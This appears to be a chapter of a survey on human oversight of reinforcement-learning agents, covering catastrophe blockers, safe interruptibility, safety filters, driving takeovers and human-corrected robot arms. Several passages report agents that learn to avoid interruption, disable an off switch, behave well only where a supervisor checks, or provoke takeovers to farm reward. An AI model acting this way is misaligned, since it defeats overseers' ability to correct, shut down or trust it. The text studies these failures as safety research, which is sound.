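The ratio was this low because a new agent attempts catastrophes constantly. After 200,000 frames the Pong agent had learned to avoid them, and ρ rose to about 100,000. Training a blocker takes longer with an agent that already behaves well, because examples of catastrophes are rarer. Collecting the same 120 examples from this more careful agent would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds. That is about 110 days without a break, or more than 330 eight-hour working days, for a classifier that only has to learn where the bottom of the screen is.

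Montezuma's Revenge is a much harder game, in which the player explores a series of rooms and can die by falling from ledges. Agents in 2017 might have needed 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges. At the speed measured in Pong, a person would need 80 million seconds, or about two and a half years, to judge every frame. Saunders and colleagues estimate a year or more and conclude that their method would not scale to such games. The formula also assumes that the overseer stays fully attentive throughout.

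Blocking can make the examples harder to collect. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left, next to the first of its three barriers. When the person stopped it from shooting that barrier, the agent learned to stay to the left of the barrier and for many episodes never went near the other two. The researchers estimated that they would have needed 70 hours to record enough shots at all three. They avoided this by starting some episodes with the agent in the middle or on the right of the screen.

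Lowering N or ρ in the same formula would save human time. A classifier that learns from fewer examples lowers N, and an agent that deliberately looks for catastrophes while a person is there to block them lowers ρ. The person could also take breaks while the agent is far from danger, but a program would then have to decide when to call them back, without missing any new kind of catastrophe. People cannot get much faster, since they need at least a tenth of a second per observation.

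### What an agent learns from an override

When an overseer replaces an action, the agent also learns from what happens next, and it may learn something its designers did not intend. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching boxes is more important and brings a larger reward. It rains half the time, and a person then shuts the robot down and carries it inside. These interruptions make outdoor work less rewarding, so the robot may learn to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it learns to behave as though nobody would interrupt it again.

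They show the problem with a small calculation. An agent can stay in one place and earn 0.9 at every step, or move to a second place for a reward of 1 and earn another 1 there, unless a person interrupts it and it gets 0. The discount factor is 0.5. Without interruptions, the agent should move, because earning 1 at every step is worth 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2, while staying is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8. If the person interrupts half the time, moving is worth at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.75, even if no further interruptions follow. An agent that takes the interruptions into account will therefore stay where nobody can interrupt it.

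Whether an agent takes interruptions into account depends on its learning rule. Q-learning assumes the agent will take the best next action, so its estimate doesn't change if a person forces the agent to do something else. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible. Sarsa, a closely related rule, uses the value of the action that follows, so frequent interruptions lower its estimates. Using an action drawn from the agent's own policy in the calculation, instead of the one the person imposed, fixes this.

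Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this analysis to any situation where the executed action may differ from the one the agent chose. Their model, the modified-action Markov decision process, adds to the usual states, actions and rewards a probability P(a | π, s) that action a is carried out in state s when the agent's policy is π. This can describe the effect of an overseer, a safety rule or a damaged motor. Because the probability can depend on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who first tests how the agent would behave elsewhere.

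Langlois and Everitt built a test of this kind. The agent can do a task in simulation or in reality, and in both it can earn an extra point by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what it would do in the simulation. If it would cheat there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points. The researchers ran four learning rules on this test and on two small grid worlds, one where the agent can disable its off switch and another where it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which its movements become erratic.

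| Learning rule | Supervision test | Off switch | Whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Chose the real task, tried to cheat and was caught | Left it alone | Drank it |
| Virtual Sarsa (uses the agent's own next action) | Same as Q-learning | Left it alone | Drank it |
| Empirical Sarsa (uses the executed next action) | Chose the simulation and cheated there | Disabled it | Avoided it |
| Evolution strategies (keep the policies that earn most) | Behaved well in simulation and cheated in reality | Disabled it | Avoided it |

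Evolution strategies earned the most reward in the supervision test by behaving well wherever the supervisor looked. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable because their cheating is obvious to the supervisor. However, the whisky example shows that an agent that ignores changes to its actions also ignores damage to itself.

A designer can influence the outcome by choosing which action the agent records. Q-learning ignores the override if the agent stores the action that was carried out, but adapts to it if the agent stores the action it proposed, because the override then becomes part of how the environment responds. Saunders and colleagues attached the penalty to the proposed action so that the agent would learn from being blocked. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic on the executed action, since the critic would otherwise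 credit results to actions that never took place. It also warns that a policy trained behind a filter may come to rely on the filter.

These theorems are of limited help with the Atari agents. The convergence proofs cover agents that keep a table of values and try every action in every state repeatedly, but the Atari agents used neural networks. Orseau and Armstrong also require that interruptions sometimes fail during learning so that the agent can still explore, which no overseer could allow when a failure could lead to a real catastrophe. They left open whether algorithms that adjust the policy directly can be made safely interruptible, and the agents in Pong and Road Runner used such an algorithm.

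### Filters that look ahead

Newer systems called safety filters also check each proposed action and correct it if necessary. The Atari blocker learned which actions a person had stopped, whereas many safety filters estimate whether the agent could still avoid harm after taking the action. This lets them deal with accidents that begin well before the harm occurs.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, start from a harm function h(s), which is positive when a state is unsafe. A critic then estimates the worst harm that will follow from an action if the agent does its best to avoid harm afterwards:

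Q(s, a) = max { h(s), min Q(s′, a′) }

The minimum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. Suppose a robot is well clear of a person, with h = −2, but is moving so fast that even its best reaction would lead to a collision with a harm of 0.5. The value is then max(−2, 0.5) = 0.5. Since this is above zero, the filter changes the action before any collision happens.

In simulation, a humanoid robot walked near areas that represented people. It stayed out of them in 80.37 per cent of 4,096 runs without the filter and 99.95 per cent with it, or all but about two runs. With the filter, the robot kept 97 per cent of its return. When the researchers pushed the robot at the start of each run, the filter raised the share of safe runs from 21.53 to 85.45 per cent, partly because the robot learned to fall away from the protected area. A simpler filter based on a hand-written model reached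 84.52 per cent in the same test, so learning the filter added little safety there. The team also ran the controller on a real robot but gave no safety statistics for it.

Zhang and colleagues dealt with forgetting by keeping old unsafe experiences in a large replay buffer, so the critic continued to learn from them after the policy had changed. They also found that the policy should train with the filter in place. On a simulated driving task, a policy that had not adapted to the filter received less than half as much reward as one that had.

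Oh and colleagues proved that an agent that trains and operates with a perfect filter, one that intervenes only when an action would make failure unavoidable, can match the best safe policy in the long run. In their experiments with a simulated car, one filter checked each action by simulating what would happen if the car then tried to reach safety. It allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. Its safety guarantee depended on an accurate simulator and on a stationary car being safe. A filter that relied only on a learned value allowed some violations.

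The proof assumes that the filter stays on after training, as the Atari blocker did. *CBF-RL* (2025) tries to make the filter unnecessary after training by filtering actions during training and rewarding those that need no correction. Robots trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with the filter switched off.

Filters that work from camera images are much less reliable. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, 2025) describes one for failures that are hard to put into a formula, such as spilling the contents of a bag. A classifier learns to recognise failure, and the filter plans ahead inside a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows how such a model can go wrong in unfamiliar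 situations. When a simulated car entered a danger zone that was missing from the training data, the model predicted that the car would reappear somewhere safe. This is similar to the blind spot in Road Runner.

They train several predictors and treat strong disagreement between them as a danger. They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. The arm failed in 41 per cent of attempts without a filter, 30 per cent with a plain filter and 20 per cent with the new one. Because of the extra caution, the arm ran out of time in 8 per cent of attempts, up from 1 per cent. Another recent filter takes its safety rules in words. In one test on a grasping task, *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports violation rates of 46 per cent for a filter that covered several rules and 56 per cent for one trained on a single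 rule.

### Less labelling, but not no labour

The humanoid and the simulated car needed no human labels because the researchers could define harm themselves. For the humanoid, they measured how far any part of its body reached into a protected area. The filters could then learn from as many simulated accidents as needed. This removes the labelling work that Saunders and colleagues calculated, but only where people can define harm precisely and simulate it well. Their overseer was meant for cases where people can't do this.

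Without such a definition, somebody still has to collect and label failures. For a real robot arm playing Jenga, Seo and colleagues recorded 720 attempts, 90 of which ended in failure. Causing that many failures would be unacceptable if the robot were handling anything fragile or alive.

In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) reduced the human's work to watching a robot, often in simulation, and stopping it when it looked unsafe. Their program stores the states in which people stopped the robot and raises an alarm whenever a new state is too similar to one of them. About 25 unsafe examples can be enough. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the alarm threshold so that the share of missed failures stays, on average, below a limit the user chooses.

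That limit cannot be zero, and a strict limit again requires a lot of human labour. If N past failures and one new one come from the same source, the new one is equally likely to hold any rank when they are ordered by how unusual they are. The chance that it is the most unusual is 1 / (N + 1). With 25 examples this is 1/26, so the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is about 4 per cent, unless it raises the alarm in every state. To guarantee a miss rate of one in a thousand, it needs 999 failures. The rarer failures are, the more runs people have to watch to find them, just as with the ratio ρ in Pong. The guarantee applies only to the policy that people watched. An agent that goes on learning can find new ways to fail, as the one in Road Runner did.

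*UniIntervene++* trains a program to decide when a robot arm needs correcting and which of two automatic controllers should do it. Across five real tasks, the human intervention rate was 0.77 per cent, compared with 54.03 per cent for an established method in which a person made all the corrections. A person still had to be ready to take over in an emergency, so the lower rate does not mean less watching.

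## Driving agents trained by taking over the wheel

A person who blocks an agent's action shows it that the action was wrong, and one who takes the wheel also shows it what to do instead. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) used such takeovers to train an agent to drive a simulated car in about 50 minutes, with about 30 crashes during training. An agent that learned the same task without a person crashed almost 2,800 times. But when the two agents drove alone on new roads, they crashed about equally often.

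Researchers disagree about what the learner should infer from a takeover. It could mean that the person's action was right, that the agent's behaviour was wrong, or only that the person's action was better than the agent's. How good the human driver has to be depends on which interpretation the training method uses.

### One takeover, four readings

Suppose steering commands run from −1 (full left) to +1 (full right). The car is drifting towards the left edge of the road, the agent steers −0.5, and the person takes over and steers +0.2.

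Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, treat the person's action as the right one. Their program records what the person does during the takeover and trains the policy to copy it. With squared error, a common measure of the difference between two actions, the loss is

L = (π(s) − a_h)²

where π(s) is the policy's action in state s and a_h is the person's. In the example the loss is (−0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.49, and training moves the policy's action towards +0.2. The program does not use the agent's own action, so the agent learns nothing from the mistake itself. It also copies a clumsy correction as faithfully as a good one, so this method needs a skilled driver. Copying is still in use: *Learning from Human Driving*, a paper from 2026, describes a framework that clones a human driver's behaviour while the car is running.

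People can often see that a car is going wrong without knowing the best way to correct it. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied this would learn to brake at the last moment, when it should have avoided the situation altogether. RLIF therefore learns from the timing of the takeover. The step that led to it gets a reward of −1, every other step gets 0, and the critic learns from these rewards in the usual way:

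L = (Q(s, a) − [r + γ Q(s′, a′)])²

In the example, steering −0.5 gets a reward of −1. With γ = 0.9, an action that leads to this penalty three steps later has a value of −0.9³, or about −0.73, so the agent also learns to avoid the actions that lead up to the mistake. The person's +0.2 gets no extra reward. RLIF can work with a poor driver, as long as that driver takes over at the right moments.

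Li and colleagues' method, HACO (Human-AI Copilot Optimization), assumes that the person's action was better than the agent's. It uses no reward from the environment. During takeovers, it trains the critic to rank the two actions by minimising

L = Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h)

where a_n is the agent's action. If the critic values −0.5 at 0.3 and +0.2 at 0.1, the loss is 0.2, and training lowers the value of the agent's action and raises that of the person's. Nothing in this formula stops the gap from growing. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, therefore set fixed targets of +1 and −1 in their method, PVP:

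L = (Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)²

With the same values, the loss is 0.81 + 1.69 = 2.5, and it reaches zero once the critic has learned both targets. In one driving simulator, PVP agents completed 73 per cent of test drives with this loss and 27 per cent with an unbounded ranking. The unbounded ranking made the policy pick up the person's most extreme actions too quickly.

The person does not take over at most of the steps in the agent's experience. HACO and PVP spread the values from takeovers to these other steps with a version of the Q-learning rule that leaves out the reward. When Peng and colleagues switched this off, the share of completed test drives fell from 86 to 22 per cent. Both methods need a person who acts better than the agent at every takeover, because they rank the person's action higher even when the agent was right.

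Wu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop AI*, do not take this for granted. Their agent learns from an ordinary reward, and the program decides how closely to copy each human action. The policy's loss is

L = −Q(s, π(s)) + I ω (a_h − π(s))²

where I is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise. The Q-value favours actions that promise a high reward, while the squared difference favours copying the person. The weight ω sets the balance between them:

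ω = λᵏ × (max{exp[Q(s, a_h) − Q(s, π(s))], 1} − 1)

The training episode number is k, and λ is slightly below 1, so the weight ω shrinks as training goes on. Suppose the critic gives the person's action, +0.2, a value of 0.6 and the agent's action, −0.5, a value of 0.1. At the start, ω is exp(0.5) − 1, or about 0.65. With λ = 0.99, it falls to about 0.24 by episode 100. If the critic gives the agent's action the higher value, ω is 0 and the policy does not copy the person.

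This method can ignore a bad driver's actions only if the critic correctly rates them as bad. But human actions carry the most weight early in training, when the critic has been trained on the least data.

### Putting a price on takeovers

An agent that learns from takeovers may come to depend on them. Peng and colleagues first tried a simpler scheme that gave every human action a reward of +1. The agent learned nothing useful because it exploited the reward by always driving badly, so that the person always took over and every step earned +1. They could not also give the agent's rejected action a reward of −1, because the critic can learn from a reward only if it has the state that the action led to, and the rejected action never took place.

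Li and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they trained HACO without penalising it for takeovers. The agent drove straight for the edge of the road, where a person had always rescued it during training. On test drives without a person, it never reached its destination.

To prevent this, HACO charges the agent a cost when a takeover begins:

C = 1 − (a_n · a_h) / (|a_n| |a_h|)

This is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two commands, each of which combines steering and acceleration. In the example, if the agent and the person both accelerate by 0.5, the commands are (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.5), and the cost is about 0.61. The cost is 0 when the commands point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Another critic estimates the total future cost, and the policy learns to maximise the ordinary Q-value minus this estimate.

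A flat penalty of 1 per takeover worked far worse. The agent did not move during the tests. Li and colleagues attribute this to people reacting late, when the agent may already be correcting its mistake, so that a flat penalty punishes the correction. This agent had fewer crashes per test drive than the full method (0.42 compared with 0.79), but it completed none of its drives.

The cosine formula also has a weakness, because it ignores the strength of an action. If the agent brakes gently and the person brakes hard when the car is going straight, the angle between their commands is zero, so the cost is also zero.

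The agent also receives no penalty for a dangerous manoeuvre that the person misses. A falling takeover rate can therefore mean either that the agent has become safer or that the person doesn't notice the remaining dangers. HACO's takeover rate fell during training, but test drives without a person were needed to show how safely the agent drove. The method in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) penalises safety violations as well as takeovers, which helps when a program can detect the violation without the person's help.

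### Fewer crashes, partly because training is shorter

The main tests of HACO and PVP used MetaDrive, a simulator that generates roads with traffic and obstacles. The agents trained on 50 scenes and were tested driving alone on 50 others. SAC and TD3, in the table below, are standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms that learned from a reward without human help.

| Driver | Training steps | Steps driven by a person | Crashes in training | Crashes per test drive | Test drives completed |
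|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1,000,000 | 0 | 2,760 | 0.73 | 82% |
| TD3 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,740 | 0.47 | 70% |
| HACO, original runs | 30,000 | 8,316 | 30 | 0.79 | 83% |
| HACO, rerun for the PVP study | 40,000 | 19,200 | 130 | 1.65 | 14% |
| HG-DAgger, PVP study | 51,000 | 39,000 | 56 | 1.98 | 5% |
| PVP | 40,000 | 14,600 | 77 | 0.90 | 86% |

Human guidance reduced the total number of crashes in training, but the advantage per step is much smaller. The original HACO agent, which had human guidance, crashed 1.0 times per 1,000 steps, compared with 2.8 for the unguided SAC agent. But the PVP agent, also guided, crashed 1.9 times per 1,000 steps, compared with 1.7 for the unguided TD3 agent. PVP's total was low only because its training was short. The per-step comparison is somewhat unfair to the human supervisors, because they were supervising beginners, while the averages for SAC and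 TD3 include hundreds of thousands of steps by practised agents.

The guided agents were also no safer than SAC or TD3 once they drove alone. People driving in the same simulator had 0.16 crashes per drive in the HACO study and 0.39 in the PVP study, and completed at least 97 per cent of their drives.

Results were better in CARLA, a more detailed simulator, where HACO trained for 8,000 steps in one town and then drove in another. It completed 35 per cent of its drives, the same as an unguided agent trained for 500,000 steps, and had about 12 safety violations compared with the unguided agent's 81. HACO's agents drove cautiously and often gave way at junctions. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents learned this from their supervisors, who usually slowed the car down to get it out of danger.

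All these results come from small experiments. Li and colleagues ran HACO three times in MetaDrive, with one person in each run. They ran the rival human-guided methods and most variants of HACO only once each. Peng and colleagues recruited five students, all with driving licences and experience of video games, and reported results for the best version of each agent from training.

HACO's two results, 83 and 14 per cent, show how much such experiments can vary. The supervisor used a steering wheel in the original study and a keyboard in the rerun. Peng and colleagues point to the method itself, because HACO draws training examples evenly from all experience, and few of those examples are human actions. One driving policy kept forgetting how to pull away at the start, although the person had shown it several times. To avoid this, PVP draws half of each batch from human driving.

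HACO also picks its actions partly at random, which makes the car swerve. When Peng and colleagues added randomness to PVP in CARLA, the share of completed drives fell from 73 to 20 per cent, even though people did almost twice as much driving. Participants said they found it hard to react when the car suddenly turned towards the side of the road. In the main study, they rated how relaxed they felt while training each agent at 4.7 out of 5 for PVP and 2.3 for HACO.

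### With and without the driver

Wu and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, with 40 participants in a driving simulator. The agent controlled only the steering and had to overtake other vehicles without hitting them, a pedestrian or the edge of the road. A person took over by turning the wheel more than five degrees, and the agent regained control when the wheel had been still for 0.2 seconds.

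In the main comparison, ten licensed drivers practised for half an hour and then trained agents with three different methods. Training lasted 500 episodes, and the drivers supervised 30 out of every 100. An episode ended when the car crashed, so a longer episode generally meant better driving. Episodes lasted 93 steps on average with the new method and 44 without human help. Wu and colleagues report episode lengths and rewards but do not count crashes, so their study provides less evidence about safety during training than the HACO and PVP studies do.

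The agents then drove alone in five new scenarios. Those trained with the new method completed every drive, and those trained without a person completed 84.6 per cent. Agents trained with two older forms of human guidance did worse than the unguided ones, completing 76.9 and 65.3 per cent. One older method carried out the person's actions without training the policy to copy them, and the other trained the policy to copy them but gave that copying a fixed weight. Wu and colleagues suspect that bad human actions disrupted the agents' training.

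In another experiment, fifteen new participants guided already trained agents for ten drives and then let them drive alone for twenty. During the guided drives, the average reward was between 1.02 and 1.06 for all three methods. During the unguided drives, it was 0.92 for the new method, 0.76 for the one with a fixed weight and 0.19 for the one that did not copy the person.

Constant supervision brought little benefit. When participants watched every episode, they drove for 25 per cent of the steps, compared with 15 per cent when they watched only some. The difference in the agents' rewards was not statistically significant, and people found part-time supervision less tiring.

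### How good the driver has to be

Wu and colleagues conclude that their method needs no particular skill from the driver. They tested this with ten people who had not practised on the simulator, five of whom had no driving licence. Agents trained by these people earned an average reward of −0.48, compared with −0.21 for agents trained by practised drivers. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), but with ten people in each group the study could easily have missed a real effect. The gap was wider while the people themselves were driving (−0.46 compared with −0.03).

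Luo and colleagues varied skill more systematically by using programs as the experts. The table shows results for a simulated robot hand that had to turn a pen. A score of 100 is the level of a very good reference expert.

| Expert's skill | HG-DAgger | RLIF | RLIF with takeovers at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90 | 73 | 88 | 43 |
| About 40 | 60 | 81 | 34 |
| About 10 | 29 | 64 | 28 |

With RLIF, the agent ended up far better than the weakest expert. The difference was even greater on a simulated walking robot, where RLIF reached 103 and HG-DAgger reached 12 with an expert at level 20.

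However, these experts drove poorly but had good judgment about when to take over. A separate Q-function decided when they should do so, and it was right 95 per cent of the time by its own standard. When Luo and colleagues made this Q-function less accurate, the agents did worse. The simulations did not cover experts who were poor at both driving and judging when a car is in trouble, as a bad human driver may be.

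Luo and colleagues tested RLIF with a human operator on a real robot arm, but not on driving. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, succeeding every time after about 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95 per cent success. One person timed their interventions well enough for these two tasks, where mistakes are easy to see and develop more slowly than in traffic.

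More recent work also treats human corrections with caution. *ROVE* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, assumes that corrections vary in quality because such robots are hard to control remotely. It also cites research in which the handover itself made a robotic hand jump abruptly and then perform worse.

### Takeovers that come too late

A person makes training safer only if they react in time. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) studied late takeovers in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*. If someone takes the controls just before a robot hits a tree, the robot learns how to avoid a tree at the last moment but not how to stay on its path. People then have to keep taking over until they do so early enough to correct the original mistake.

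In their model, a supervisor adds up the agent's recent errors and takes over when the sum exceeds a threshold. If each step adds an error of 0.1, an attentive supervisor with a threshold of 0.5 takes over at the sixth step, and a distracted one with a threshold of 2 at the twenty-first. The threshold rises during training because people come to trust an improving agent to recover on its own.

The human supervisors in the study often took over late without being told to delay. Several times they reacted too slowly or waited to see whether the agent would recover. Sometimes they took over too late to prevent a crash.

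Zhu and colleagues ask supervisors afterwards roughly how late they were. Their program then learns a cost function c by comparing stretches of driving that led to a takeover with stretches that did not, using the same formula as Christiano's reward model. The policy minimises

L = c(s, π(s))² + (π(s) − a_h)²

plus a term that keeps the network's internal numbers small. The human action a_h is available only during takeovers, but the cost applies everywhere, so the agent can learn to avoid the early mistakes that nobody corrected. In simulated traffic and on a simulated humanoid, this reduced crashes compared with methods that ignored the delay.

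HACO's results also suggest that the timing of takeovers matters. When supervisors took over less often but drove for longer each time, the agent completed 40 per cent of its test drives instead of 83 per cent, although this was a single run.

None of this evidence gives a reaction time in seconds. Research on ordinary drivers does measure takeover time, which *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) defines as the interval between the car's request for the driver to take over and the start of manual driving. The agents in these training studies make no such request, so the person also has to notice the danger. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that many takeovers from driver-assistance systems on real roads also happen without a request. It also cites evidence that a quick takeover is not necessarily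 safe, because much depends on how well the driver understands the situation.

Peng and colleagues proved a limit on how much can go wrong during supervised training. If S is the expected number of bad actions, with later ones discounted, then

S ≤ (κ + εψ) / (1 − γ)

Here κ is the share of steps on which the agent acts badly and the person fails to step in, ε is the person's own error rate, and ψ is the intervention rate. With γ = 0.99, κ = 0.001, ε = 0.01 and ψ = 0.37, the limit is 0.47. If the agent improves and ψ drops to 0.05, the limit falls to 0.15. But if the person pays less attention as a result and κ rises to 0.005, the limit goes up to 0.55, higher than at the start.

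In the proof, the safety of training therefore depends on the person, and the theorem for HACO likewise depends on human error rates. PVP assumes that somebody is present and attentive throughout. Its experiments lasted no more than an hour each, with at least three hours of rest in between, so they provide little evidence about supervision over a working day.

### On real vehicles

The HACO, PVP and Wu studies took place entirely in simulation, but Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car. The other cars on the road were simulated, so the car could not physically hit them. One person taught the agent through a separate steering wheel and pedals, while a safety driver sat ready to intervene.

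The car had to weave between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road. On five test layouts, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. A policy trained only to copy demonstrations hit one simulated car and left the road six times. Standard DAgger had one collision and left the road once. Kelly and colleagues think people steer worse under DAgger because control switches back and forth between person and agent, so the car does not always respond to the person's steering. They warn that their road test was too small for firm conclusions.

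Kelly and colleagues also used the takeovers to estimate risk. Their policy consisted of several networks, and they recorded how much the networks' outputs differed whenever the person took over. They used the average difference over the last quarter of takeovers as a warning threshold. In simulation, the trained policy had about one collision every 1,650 metres when it started in situations below the threshold, and one every 130 metres in those above it. Takeovers can thus help identify situations where the agent should not drive alone. They add that their method is unsuitable wherever a person cannot recognise danger and react quickly.

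Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, adapted PVP for a real unmanned ground vehicle. Their critic predicts a range of possible returns for each action instead of a single value. The targets are again +1 for human actions and −1 for rejected ones. They report that the vehicle learned to drive in the real world within a practical amount of time.

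## Robot arms corrected by hand until they worked alone

A robot arm that practises on a real motherboard can break it, so training on hardware has to be short and gentle. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Luo, Xu and colleagues trained arms to insert memory cards, assemble a shelf and flip an object in a pan while a person corrected them with a hand controller. Their system, HIL-SERL, learned most tasks within two and a half hours and then succeeded in all 100 test trials of each task without help. *Science Robotics* published the study in 2025. Of the eight cases, it offers the strongest evidence that human corrections can make learning fast on real hardware. But when other laboratories compared HIL-SERL with their own methods in 2026, it did worse and never succeeded on two tasks.

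### How the training works

The robot first needs a signal for success. For most tasks, Luo and colleagues trained a success classifier, a network that predicts from camera images whether the task is complete. To collect training data for it, an operator moves the arm with a 3D mouse and presses a button when the task is complete. This yields some 200 images of success and 1,000 of unfinished work in about five minutes. The classifier then supplies the reward, which is 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise.

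The classifiers were 95 to 99 per cent accurate, but small error rates matter when a program checks ten images a second. If a classifier labelled 1 per cent of unfinished states as successes, and its errors were independent, 63 per cent of ten-second attempts would contain a false reward. In practice, errors tend to recur on similar images, so the policy can learn to exploit a specific mistake, like the false grasp in OpenAI's experiment. Luo and colleagues therefore collected extra images of the cases that the classifier got wrong.

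Training then goes through these steps:

1. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the program puts them in a demonstration buffer.
2. The policy starts to control the arm, choosing ten actions a second. Its experience goes into a second replay buffer.
3. When the arm gets stuck or heads for a state from which it cannot recover, the operator takes over with the 3D mouse and then hands control back.
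4. The program stores each correction in both buffers, but the policy's own actions only in the second.
5. The learner draws half of every training batch from each buffer and updates the critic and the policy.
6. The operator steps in less often as the policy improves, until the intervention rate reaches zero.

As in PVP, drawing equally from both buffers keeps the human examples from becoming rare in training. Twenty ten-second demonstrations contain about 2,000 steps, while the training run for the memory card produced 32,000. Ignoring the corrections, each demonstration step was being sampled about 16 times as often as a step from the second buffer by the end of that run.

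HIL-SERL learns from what the corrections lead to, whereas HG-DAgger copies them, so an arm trained with HIL-SERL can become faster than its teacher. A policy trained by imitation took 8.3 seconds on average to insert the memory card, and the HIL-SERL policy took 4.8. Discounting favours faster attempts because it makes a reward worth less the later it arrives. With the discount factor of 0.97 used for this task, the final reward is worth 0.23 at the start of a 4.8-second attempt and 0.08 at the start of an 8.3-second one.

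A separate controller protects the hardware on most tasks. It runs 1,000 times a second and pulls the arm towards its target position like a spring, with a force that grows with the arm's distance from the target. The controller limits that distance so that the policy can try random actions without pressing the arm hard into an object. With a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, for example, a limit of 5 millimetres would cap the spring force at 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water, although damping can add to this. The tasks with fast movements, flipping an object in a pan and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, used a different controller that commands forces directly.

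### What the arms learned

The researchers trained policies for 12 tasks or parts of tasks. Eleven took between 1 and 2.5 hours to train, and the other, fitting a flexible timing belt with two arms, took 6 hours. The table shows some of them.

| Task | Training time | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Seconds per attempt, imitation | Seconds per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
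| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Press a cable into a clip | 1.25 h | 95% | 100% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Fit a car dashboard part (two arms) | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Fit a timing belt (two arms) | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 h | 8% | 100% | not given | not given |
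| Flip an object in a pan | 1 h | 46% | 100% | 3.9 | 3.8 |

Across all 12 tasks, imitation succeeded 49.7 per cent of the time. On ten, the comparison was close to fair, because the imitation method, HG-DAgger, had as many demonstrations and training episodes as HIL-SERL and roughly as many interventions. For Jenga and the pan, where the arm is hard to correct in mid-movement, the researchers compared HIL-SERL with plain copying of 50 and 200 demonstrations. Without these two tasks, imitation averaged 54.2 per cent.

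Luo and colleagues credit the difference to practice. Their policy tries many slightly wrong actions and learns what follows, while an imitator learns only from what people did. To examine this on the memory card task, they added random changes of up to 0.2 to each action, on a scale from −1 to 1, and recorded how much the Q-value varied. It varied most along a funnel-shaped path to the slot, where a small error can ruin the attempt. The arm spent more of its time in this funnel as training went on, while the HG-DAgger policy's movements were more spread out. This explanation fits the data, but the researchers examined only one task this way.

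To find out whether the corrections mattered, they also trained without them on three tasks.

| Human help | Memory card | Car dashboard | Pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Full method, with 20 to 30 demonstrations | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Ten times as many demonstrations could not replace corrections on the two assembly tasks, where the arm has to react to contact. Demonstrations were enough for the pan, and the Jenga policy also learned from 30 demonstrations without live corrections. The evidence for corrections therefore comes from tasks where small errors build up and the arm has to respond to them.

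Corrections were more effective than demonstrations, but they may also have taken more of the operator's time, which the comparison did not hold equal. Recording 200 ten-second demonstrations takes about 33 minutes plus resets, while training with corrections kept an operator at the memory card task for up to an hour and a half.

### What a perfect score establishes

An arm that succeeds 100 times in 100 trials may still fail sometimes. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent confidence limit is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

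(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 100 trials, p is about 0.03, so the result rules out failure rates above about 3 per cent at this level of confidence. Luo and colleagues also chained three policies to assemble a whole shelf, allowing up to two attempts for each policy. This worked in all ten trials, which rules out only failure rates above about 26 per cent.

The 12 tasks together had no failures in 1,200 trials, which puts their average failure rate below 0.25 per cent at the same level of confidence. One task could still be much less reliable than the average.

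Luo and colleagues suggest using HIL-SERL in factories that make many different products in small batches. An arm working without a break would insert 750 memory cards an hour at 4.8 seconds per card. A failure rate of 3 per cent would mean more than 20 failed insertions an hour. The true rate may be far lower, but showing that it is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 successes in a row, which is four hours of insertions plus the time for resets.

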